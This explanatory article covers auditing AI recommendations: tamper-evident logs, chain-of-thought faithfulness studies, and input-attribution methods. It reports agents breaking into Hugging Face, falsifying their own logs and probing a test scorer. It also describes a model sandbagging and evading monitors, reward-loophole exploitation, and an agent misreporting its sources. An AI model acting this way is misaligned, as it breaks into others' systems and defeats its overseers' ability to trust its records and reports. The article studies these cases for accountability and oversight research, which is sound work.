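For the reading, 33 × 10 + 35 = 365, which leaves a remainder of 74. If someone changes 35 to 45, the sum is 375 and the remainder 84. Anyone who repeats the calculation will notice that the stored hash is still 74. Replacing it with 84 makes the next hash wrong, and correcting that one makes the following hash wrong, through to the end of the log. The toy rule has only 97 possible results, so different entries will often share a hash. Real hash functions have so many possible results that nobody can, in practice, find a second entry with the same hash.

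Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free software package by Brian Kuan that builds such a chain for AI agents. The package adds a line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the supplier's permission.

According to Help Net Security, a chain that the owner holds proves that nobody altered or reordered its entries, but not that every entry is there. The owner could delete an awkward day and recalculate the later hashes, and the chain would still be consistent. But the same method would also hide an alteration. If the owner of the toy log changed the reading to 0.45% and stored the hashes in the right-hand column, the log would pass every check. The chain therefore proves that an entry is unaltered only to someone who has a later hash that the owner could not change.

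A witness, an outside party who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash, can detect changes to the log. After the approval, a witness to the toy log would store 4 and 65. If the owner then changes the reading and recalculates the hashes, the fourth hash becomes 95. If the owner deletes the reading instead, only three entries remain, and the last hash is 39. The witness can detect either change by comparing the log with the stored numbers. Once the log has grown to 50 entries, the witness can still check that the fourth entry has the hash 65.

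A witness can't detect changes made before it stores its numbers. If it stores them at 14:30, the owner can still rewrite the 14:01 entries at 14:20. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged, or correct a false reading that was logged faithfully. The witness has to be independent of the owner, because one run by the supplier proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund his work with a paid witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, although the toy log shows that it is sound. His package is at an early stage, and its users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

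Wenzel, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions*, go further by removing the owner's control over writing the log. They run the model in a protected part of the processor that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. Software there signs each record with a secret key, so someone who changes a record without the key cannot produce a new valid signature.

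The system makes one record of the model's training, with the data, settings, software versions and test results. For each decision, it makes a separate record with the input, the raw output, the confidence score, the threshold that turned the score into a decision, the time, and a link to the training record. A signature ties this record to its decision, so a user who requires a valid record with every decision would notice if one were missing.

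Wenzel and colleagues tested the system on an app that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, not on a language model. Training with it took 157 times as long as in an ordinary software container and 325 times as long as directly on the machine. Almost 99% of the protected run was spent on start-up work such as loading software and data, so the slowdown should be proportionally smaller for longer training runs. But large language models generally need graphics processors, and the team had no access to any with this protection. The researchers suggest that the slowdown may limit the method to the final versions of systems for high-stakes decisions.

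"Full traceability" in the paper's title refers to what went into a decision. A signed record can show that the app received a certain photograph and estimated a 92% chance (an invented figure) that the item pictured was edible, but not that the photograph was genuine or that the model relied on the right part of it.

### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents acted without anyone's approval, rather than recommending actions to an operator. Investigators then had to work out from records what the agents had done and why. Someone at the column a month later faces the same problem on a far smaller scale.

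Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind the intrusion. Its staff had used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so staff switched to an openly available model on their own machines. This also kept the passwords and keys in the logs inside the company.

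Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, which is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, which the company recovered by matching the agents' own logs with those of its platform. Reading these actions at one a minute would take about twelve days without a break. Kuan told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face, only some of the agents' logs could be retrieved. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but an investigator cannot simply skip the failures, because they help to show what the agents were looking for.

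OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the record. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), an account of a talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. A much milder version of this problem could arise at the column, where the plant and the model's provider each keep a log. If both store the same identifier for each model call, they can at least match their entries.

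#### What METR could and could not recover

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

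The investigators could not read all this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run models. After they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI provided a more complete set on their last visit, but the data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, until they learned on the last visit that it was part of an agent's name.

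The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. A hash chain would not have prevented this, since it protects an entry only after the software writes it. The software has to capture each action at a point the agent cannot influence, for example in the tool that carries it out.

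#### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Both conclusions are inferences from records, but METR had the agents' messages and chains of thought. According to these, the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Information about the scorer might have helped with that problem, but a copy of the answers would not have.

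METR's explanation therefore fits more of the evidence. It still relies heavily on the agents' chains of thought and messages, which contain declared links. The investigators could compare what the agents wrote with what they later did, which makes the account more credible but doesn't prove that a particular belief caused the attack. Proving that would require experiments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

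### Privacy, storage and retention

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a recommendation is also sensitive. At the column, it would contain colleagues' notes, customers' specifications and the name of every operator who rejected the assistant's advice.

Halo-record keeps the raw arguments of tool calls out of its log. It stores a hash and a summary of each value, and uses pattern matching to remove common forms of passwords and personal data from the summary. Pattern matching can find an email address, but it would probably miss a comment in a note that "the new man on nights wastes steam". The hash lets an investigator confirm that a surviving copy of the note is genuine, but not recover a lost one. A plain hash of a short value such as "12.0" conceals very little, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all likely steam flows and compare them with the one in the log.

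The plant could instead keep the full text in a separate store with restricted access and put only its hash in the chain. When it has to delete a note, the plant removes the text and leaves the hash, so the chain remains valid. An investigator would then know that the model had received a note but not what was in it.

The text takes little storage space. If each recommendation involves 200 kilobytes of text and the assistant makes one every five minutes, that is 288 recommendations and 57.6 megabytes a day, or about 21 gigabytes a year. Much of this is the same procedure repeated, and the plant needs to store each version only once.

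A model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text, take up far more space than the text itself. A hypothetical but realistic model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), would generate 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. At four characters per token, the 200 kilobytes of text contain about 50,000 tokens, so the activations for a single recommendation would fill about 66 gigabytes. The plant can keep all the text, but if it needed the activations it would have to recompute them, which requires the model.

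Outside providers that run models for a plant commonly delete its prompts and answers after a period that depends on the contract, and some never release the full reasoning text. The plant should therefore save each prompt and answer at the time of the call and keep them for at least as long as the law requires. It cannot save the provider's model, so any test that reruns the prompt with the shift note removed has to happen before the provider retires that version. Otherwise, the plant has to use a model whose files it can keep.

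## The reasons the model states

The log contains the inputs, the tool calls and the assistant's own account of its recommendation. In the invented example, the assistant wrote this before recommending 12.0 t/h: "Step 7 asks for the least steam with impurity at or below 0.5%. The analyser reads 0.35%, so there is room to cut. (2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 0.15 = 12.0." This account includes the objective and the analyser reading but not the shift note.

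The reasons a model states are declared links, and their value depends on their faithfulness, which is how often they match what caused the output. Many researchers assume that stated reasons are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

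### Which text the operator is reading

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought can therefore influence the recommendation that follows it. But the network also processes the prompt directly, so the shift note could change the recommendation without appearing in the chain of thought.

Some providers show their customers a summary of the chain of thought instead. The model doesn't use this summary to produce the recommendation, and the summary can leave out information. If the assistant had written "the shift note also wants less steam", the summary might mention only that the assistant checked the limit and calculated the lowest flow.

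The operator can also ask the assistant afterwards why it recommended the cut. The model then processes the conversation again and writes a new reply, which cannot have caused the earlier recommendation. The model may still extract some information about the cause from the original prompt, but ordinary training does not check its reply against what drove the first answer. (Pres, Li and colleagues propose such training in *Position* (2026).)

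OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not give customers the full chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide, the company does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, but developers can request a summary. OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can send back in later turns but cannot read. Documentation from the cloud company Vercel shows that summaries are also used for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship family. Anthropic hides the thinking text of Claude 5 and later models by default and offers a summary on request.

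A plant that wants the full text can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return the raw text from the company's open-weight model.

A model may not return a summary of its reasoning even when one is requested. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company's older o3 models sometimes left the summary out, particularly when the request included tools, as an agent's requests normally do. Another forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, quotes Amazon's documentation, which says that Amazon's servers summarise what Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. The plant's log should therefore record whether each piece of reasoning is the original text, a summary or a later reply.

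### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness starts with a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks it once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it:

faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

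The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested newer models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring, which the models learned to exploit, but their stated reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

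*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as the answer in the key or the one the automatic grader expected, and one moved it to the top of the list.

The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for a stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A shift note about what management wants is most like the professor's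 opinion, so the column's hint may be one of the harder kinds to detect.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double its score in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the judge's rate was 53.9%, but a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put it at 97.3%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. At the column, the sentence "the shift note asks for less steam" would likewise show only that the assistant had processed the note.

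Young compared the automatic methods with each other, not with human judgments. Young also identified each switch by comparing one run with the hint to one without, so some answers may have changed by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that an explanation that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step story. This is a reasonable objection to calling the text false, but an operator still cannot learn from the text whether the shift note mattered.

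### What reaches the answer

Operators often see only the final answer, perhaps with a short justification. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same 12 models chose the hinted wrong option in 10,506 cases. Young searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
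| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read the chains of thought.

The answer format explains much of the difference between the chains of thought and the answers more simply than suppression does, though Young often uses that term. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and in the models with the largest gaps, the answer was usually just a letter, with no reasons at all. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

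Some answers did contain a misleading reason. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. But the model chose the hinted option D and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. That explanation did not appear in the chain of thought. Young found this case while examining more than 60 by hand but does not report how common such invented explanations were.

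The keyword search could also miss a paraphrase, and for one hint it counted the common word "source" as a match. About 6.5% of the cases reached a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement. The study included no closed commercial models.

### Changing the written reasoning

A planted hint can reveal that the chain of thought omitted a cause. To find out whether the chain of thought itself affected the answer, researchers have to change it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, it did not depend on the missing part. The researchers found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

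*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a replication study, questions whether faithfulness can be measured by how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning will score badly on this test, even if the reasoning it writes is sound.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined how task difficulty affects the result. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. In the invented column example, a tester could change the result of "(2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 0.15 = 12.0" to 12.6. If the assistant then recommended 12.6 t/h, its answer would depend on the written calculation. If it still recommended 12.0 t/h, it would have noticed or bypassed the mistake.

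The table shows how often three small models followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma solved 86.5% of the school problems and 57.9% of the puzzles without interference, so its written reasoning mattered more on tasks it found harder. The kind of mistake does not explain this, because when Jia and Mu changed numbers in both school mathematics and harder, multi-step arithmetic, Gemma followed 3.9% of the mistakes in the first and 64.5% in the second. The DeepSeek model, which was specially trained in reasoning, followed fewer mistakes and did not show the same steady rise.

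The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to the automatic labels, Gemma followed the mistake in 44% of the hard puzzles, but two people who checked a random sample of its results put the figure at 24%. Their figures for academic knowledge and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three tasks stayed the same. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the results may differ for the far larger models that companies now use. Jia and Mu also stress that they tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network.

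#### Measuring each step

A reader may want to know which sentence in a long chain of thought decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this without inserting mistakes. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

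In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, but this did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%. The two sentences look alike, but only the later one led the model to find a wrong sign in its working.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main set of mathematics problems met this standard. The researchers asked language models to identify these steps from the text, and even the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when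 it was right.

They also tested the model on 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer, with and without a planted hint that the writer was not to blame. The hint reduced the share of chains of thought with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, which suggests that it usually settled the answer before the model began to write. The chains of thought written with the hint were still long and readable.

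Most of these results come from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A logically necessary step can still score zero if the model would have computed the same thing without it, so a step that scores zero may still be true and useful as an explanation. But because some steps score zero, the operator at the column cannot tell by reading whether the sentence about the analyser changed the recommendation.

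### When the model has to write it down

The hints in most of these experiments, such as "the professor thinks the answer is B", were easy for a model to use without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report, and that it will be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

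METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to decode without a chain of thought. METR found only three of these runs in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. An automatic detector that read the chain of thought but was not given the clue caught 99.3% of all runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

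METR's definition of faithfulness is looser than the one in the hint experiments. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the chain of thought attributes the multiplication to a dream, then works through the sum. METR counts this as faithful under the looser definition because the chain of thought includes the steps, although the stated source is false. When METR required the chain of thought to mention the clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues. An assistant that took a steam target from a colleague's note and attributed it to the procedure would also pass under the looser definition.

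The models date from 2025, and METR used a prompt it describes as unnatural to make them rely on the clues. Still, the experiment gives good reason to treat a long calculation differently from a passing influence. Jia and Mu's results support the same distinction, since the models they tested depended more on their written reasoning when the task was hard.

Only some tasks need written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, reports that chains of thought mainly improve performance in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often make little difference to questions of knowledge or common sense. Many recommendations involve both kinds of task. For example, a model might calculate a safe steam flow and then judge how much weight to give a colleague's wishes.

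### Whether the text will stay informative

Researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can be monitorable without stating every cause of the behaviour. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues described monitoring chains of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. According to Young, one of their concerns was training that rewards only the final answer. Such training does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and an early DeepSeek model trained this way mixed languages in its chains of thought.

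OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over its chain of thought, which was less likely to include information that revealed misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a technical report on its safety, which called the decrease "substantial".

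When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling its thinking text, and called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

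OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). This lets a model do more work before it writes the next token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer needed readable reasoning.

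An assistant that recommends steam flows has no instruction to evade a monitor, so these results are weak evidence of how often it would omit a shift note. But they show that a faithfulness rate measured on one model may not hold for its replacement. A plant that relies on stated reasons would have to retest them whenever it changes models, and with a hosted model it may be able to test only the summary.

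### The missing shift note

The operator can check the objective, the reading and the calculation in the assistant's text, but the omission of the shift note is harder to interpret. Suppose the note influences 200 of the assistant's 1,000 recommendations, and the text never mentions it in the other 800. Before reading the text, the operator should put the chance that the note influenced a given recommendation at 20%. The next table shows how much that figure should fall when the text doesn't mention the note, if the assistant omits it as often as the models in the experiments omitted their hints.

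| What the operator reads | Influenced recommendations that omit the note | Chance of influence when the text omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, at the rate in Young | 24 of 200 | 24 ÷ 824 = 3% |
| Answer only, at the rate in Young | 134 of 200 | 134 ÷ 934 = 14% |
| Chain of thought, at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate in Chen and colleagues | 150 of 200 | 150 ÷ 950 = 16% |

The operator learns a lot from the omission in one case and very little in the others. A shift note also differs from a hint that names the answer, so the true figure could lie outside this range. No one has measured the rate for the summaries that many customers receive.

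The written calculation deserves more weight than the omission, even though the assistant may not have needed it. Dividing 1.8 by 0.15 is easy enough that a capable model might get 12.0 without writing anything down. If the recommendation required balancing several columns over a day, the assistant would probably need its written working, and a mistake there would be more likely to explain a bad result. A preference for less steam requires no working in either case, so it could affect the recommendation without appearing in the text.

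If the assistant does mention the note, the operator can investigate it, but the mention doesn't prove that the note influenced the recommendation. In Young's experiments, almost every response that followed the professor's hint mentioned the professor somewhere, but the judge found that the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion in only about half of them.

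## Changing the inputs to find what drove a recommendation

The operator at the invented column can't tell from the assistant's text whether the shift note mattered. The operator can check more directly with a counterfactual test, which produces an inferred link. If the assistant recommends staying at 13.0 t/h when the note is removed, and does so on repeated runs, the note made the difference.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "contributive" attribution, which finds the inputs that led a model to make a statement, from "corroborative" attribution, which finds inputs that support the statement. If the assistant misread the analyser reading of 0.35% as 0.035%, no input would support its advice, but a contributive method should still point to that reading.

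### Scoring an action as each input arrives

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a contributive method for agents. In their opening example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The customer may well be pleased and the software reports no error, so a search for a failed step would find nothing. The agent issued the refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. Qian and colleagues use the term "agentic attribution" for the search for what led an agent to an action, whether or not the task succeeded.

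The method relies on the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an action gives the probability that the model would write exactly that action. These products are often tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

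Qian and colleagues cut the run into components, each of which is one observation or one action, such as a user's message, a tool's result, a retrieved memory or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They give the model the first component, then the first two, and so on. At each stage, software calculates ψᵢ, the log-probability of the action that the agent took in the original run, given components 1 to i. The gain from component i is the change it brings:

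gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

At the column, the action could be the entry "12.0 t/h" in the proposed-change field. With invented values, the calculation might look like this:

| Newest component | Log-probability of "12.0 t/h" | Probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of step 7 | −7.0 | 0.09% | |
| Analyser reading | −5.5 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| Shift note | −1.0 | 37% | 4.5 |

The reading makes the recommendation about 4.5 times as likely, and the note then makes it a further 90 times as likely. An assistant that followed the objective would have favoured 12.0 t/h even without the note, because the objective and the reading were enough to calculate that figure. This assistant gave it a probability of only 0.4% before the note was added, so the note drove the recommendation.

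#### Finding the sentence

A high-gain component may be long, so the method then scores each sentence in it. "Drop" is how far the log-probability falls when the sentence is missing. "Hold" compares the log-probability given the sentence alone with that given the full text:

drop = ψ(full text) − ψ(full text without the sentence)

hold = ψ(sentence alone) − ψ(full text)

The score is the sum of the two. Since the full-text term cancels, the score is simply the log-probability with the sentence alone minus the log-probability with everything except the sentence. Suppose the shift note contains two sentences, and the log-probability with the full text is −1.0 as before:

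| Sentence | ψ without it | ψ with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Management wants less steam this week." | −5.4 | −3.0 | 4.4 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| "The canteen closes early today." | −1.1 | −9.0 | 0.1 | −8.0 | −7.9 |

The first sentence scores far higher, as it should. But the hold term lowers the score of inputs that matter only in combination with others. "The analyser reads 0.35%" would support almost no action by itself, even in a plant where the assistant correctly combined it with the limit.

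#### Eight test runs

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and used the same model to calculate the scores. They designed seven of the cases themselves and took one from a public benchmark. Four of the cases show normal behaviour and four show undesirable behaviour.

In one case, the agent is a family financial adviser told to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop and reports a month later that the laptop helped to earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop received the highest gain, and the sentence about the $800 scored highest within it. One success with a different product outweighed the adviser's standing instructions, much as the shift note outweighs the objective at the column.

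In another case, the agent searched for a report, failed to find it and wrote a training manual anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The scores pointed to the user's request, which had described the report's main findings, so the inferred link contradicted the declared one. The method can also confirm that an agent behaved properly. When a delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage, the entries for heavy rain and high risk scored highest, which was consistent with the agent's rules.

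The component with the highest gain may not be the original cause. In a case about a fitness coach, that component was the agent's own earlier reply, which had switched to safer exercises after the user reported a knee injury. In the column example, the assistant's written "= 12.0" would likewise make the recommendation almost certain and receive a large gain. The investigator would then have to repeat the analysis to explain the calculation itself.

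To test the sentence scores, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only the sentences that all five marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. These rates would fit 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the methods may differ by only two cases.

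The annotations also reflect only what looked influential to the annotators, who did not measure what caused the actions, so a method could do well by picking sentences that people find plausible. The annotations would miss any influence that no reader would suspect, such as the order of two documents. The test therefore shows only agreement with human readers, and only for sentences within components that the first stage had already selected.

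### Removing inputs in many combinations

Leave-one-out is the simplest alternative. It needs one extra pass through the model for each input, which is cheap for the column's four inputs but expensive for a prompt with hundreds of sentences. *ContextCite* reduces the cost by removing many sources at once. It chooses random subsets of the sources, gives the model only those, and calculates the probability p of the original response each time. It then fits a simple formula, known as a linear surrogate, to the results:

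log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if its source is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w is that source's score. The left side converts the probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, because a straight-line formula could otherwise predict a probability above 100%. On this scale, a rise from 0.4% to 37% goes from about −5.5 to −0.5, so the shift note in the invented example would have a weight of about 5. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

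In one example from the ContextCite paper, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98 passes. If a 50,000-token prompt were split into 98 equal parts, leave-one-out would process about 4.9 million tokens. ContextCite would process about 800,000 in 32 passes, because each pass omits half the parts on average. In tests with two small models on three datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 passes matched or beat several other methods, including leave-one-out. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

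Running a smaller model in place of the original takes even less compute, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller models gave attributions less faithful to the original model. The plant doesn't need either shortcut for the column, because four inputs have only 16 combinations and it can test them all.

### Inputs that overlap

Leave-one-out can miss a cause that appears in two inputs. Suppose an email to the shift repeats the note's message. The probability of "12.0 t/h" is 37% with both present, 33% with only one of them, and 0.4% with neither. Leave-one-out measures only the drop from 37% to 33%, so neither the note nor the email seems to matter.

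The problem with calculating gains in order is that the results depend on the order chosen. Whichever message comes first receives a gain of 4.4, and the second receives only 0.1. Shapley values, used in game theory to divide credit, average each input's gain over all possible orders. Here each message would receive (4.4 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 2.25, and together they account for the full 4.5. Ten inputs have over 3.6 million possible orders, so software has to estimate the average from a sample.

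The opposite mistake occurs when two inputs have an effect only together. Removing either one eliminates the effect, so leave-one-out gives each full responsibility. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies Shapley values to the steps of an agent's run. In an artificial test where a failure required mistakes at two steps, those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of a true total of 0.91, while a third, irrelevant step received almost nothing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes this use of Shapley values as a way to detect both redundancy and synergy.

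The note and the objective also both favour less steam. If the assistant still recommends 12.0 t/h without the note, the note may have had no effect, or the objective alone may have been enough. Changing an input can separate the two better than removing one. If the tester lowers the impurity limit in the prompt from 0.5% to 0.425%, the formula gives 12.5 t/h, while the note still favours less steam. An assistant that follows the objective should then recommend 12.5 t/h, while one that follows the note has no reason to change its recommendation.

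Removing the note also shortens the prompt, which could itself have an effect. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) recommend controls that include a placebo, which is harmless text of the same length. Another control keeps the words but changes their apparent source. In a study they cite, by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, models were far more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought. At the column, a tester could use the same method to check whether the note's influence depends on the mention of management.

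### Counting answers when probabilities are missing

All the calculations so far need the probability of a given answer, which providers of hosted models may not supply. If they don't, the plant has to run each version of the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

Suppose the assistant recommends 12.0 t/h in 7 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it. If the note had no effect, all seven would fall into the same group by chance less than 1% of the time. If the result were two of five runs with the note and none of five without it, both would fall into the same group by chance 44% of the time, so the test would show very little. A single rerun, the most natural thing for an operator to try, would show even less.

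Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. According to Shah, hosted models can still give different answers because of rounding and because the provider processes several customers' requests together, and some current models may not accept a temperature setting at all. A model that runs alone on the plant's own machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its answers exactly.

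If the model writes a chain of thought, counting its answers over repeated runs may be better than using probabilities, even when they are available. The probability of "12.0 t/h" immediately after the inputs is how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning first. Letting the model reason afresh in every run tests the assistant as the plant uses it.

### Replaying an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it recommends anything, and a single early change can alter everything that follows. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers took an agent that navigates websites, removed the action it had originally chosen from its list of options, and ran it again. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of cases, and the two runs had usually reached quite different pages.

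*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this by keeping the run fixed up to one decision. It edits only what the model sees at that point, then compares several answers to the original version with several to the edited one. For the column, this would show whether the note affected the recommendation, without repeating the earlier steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), by contrast, deletes one of ten search results and lets the agent continue, to see how the missing document affects the rest of the search.

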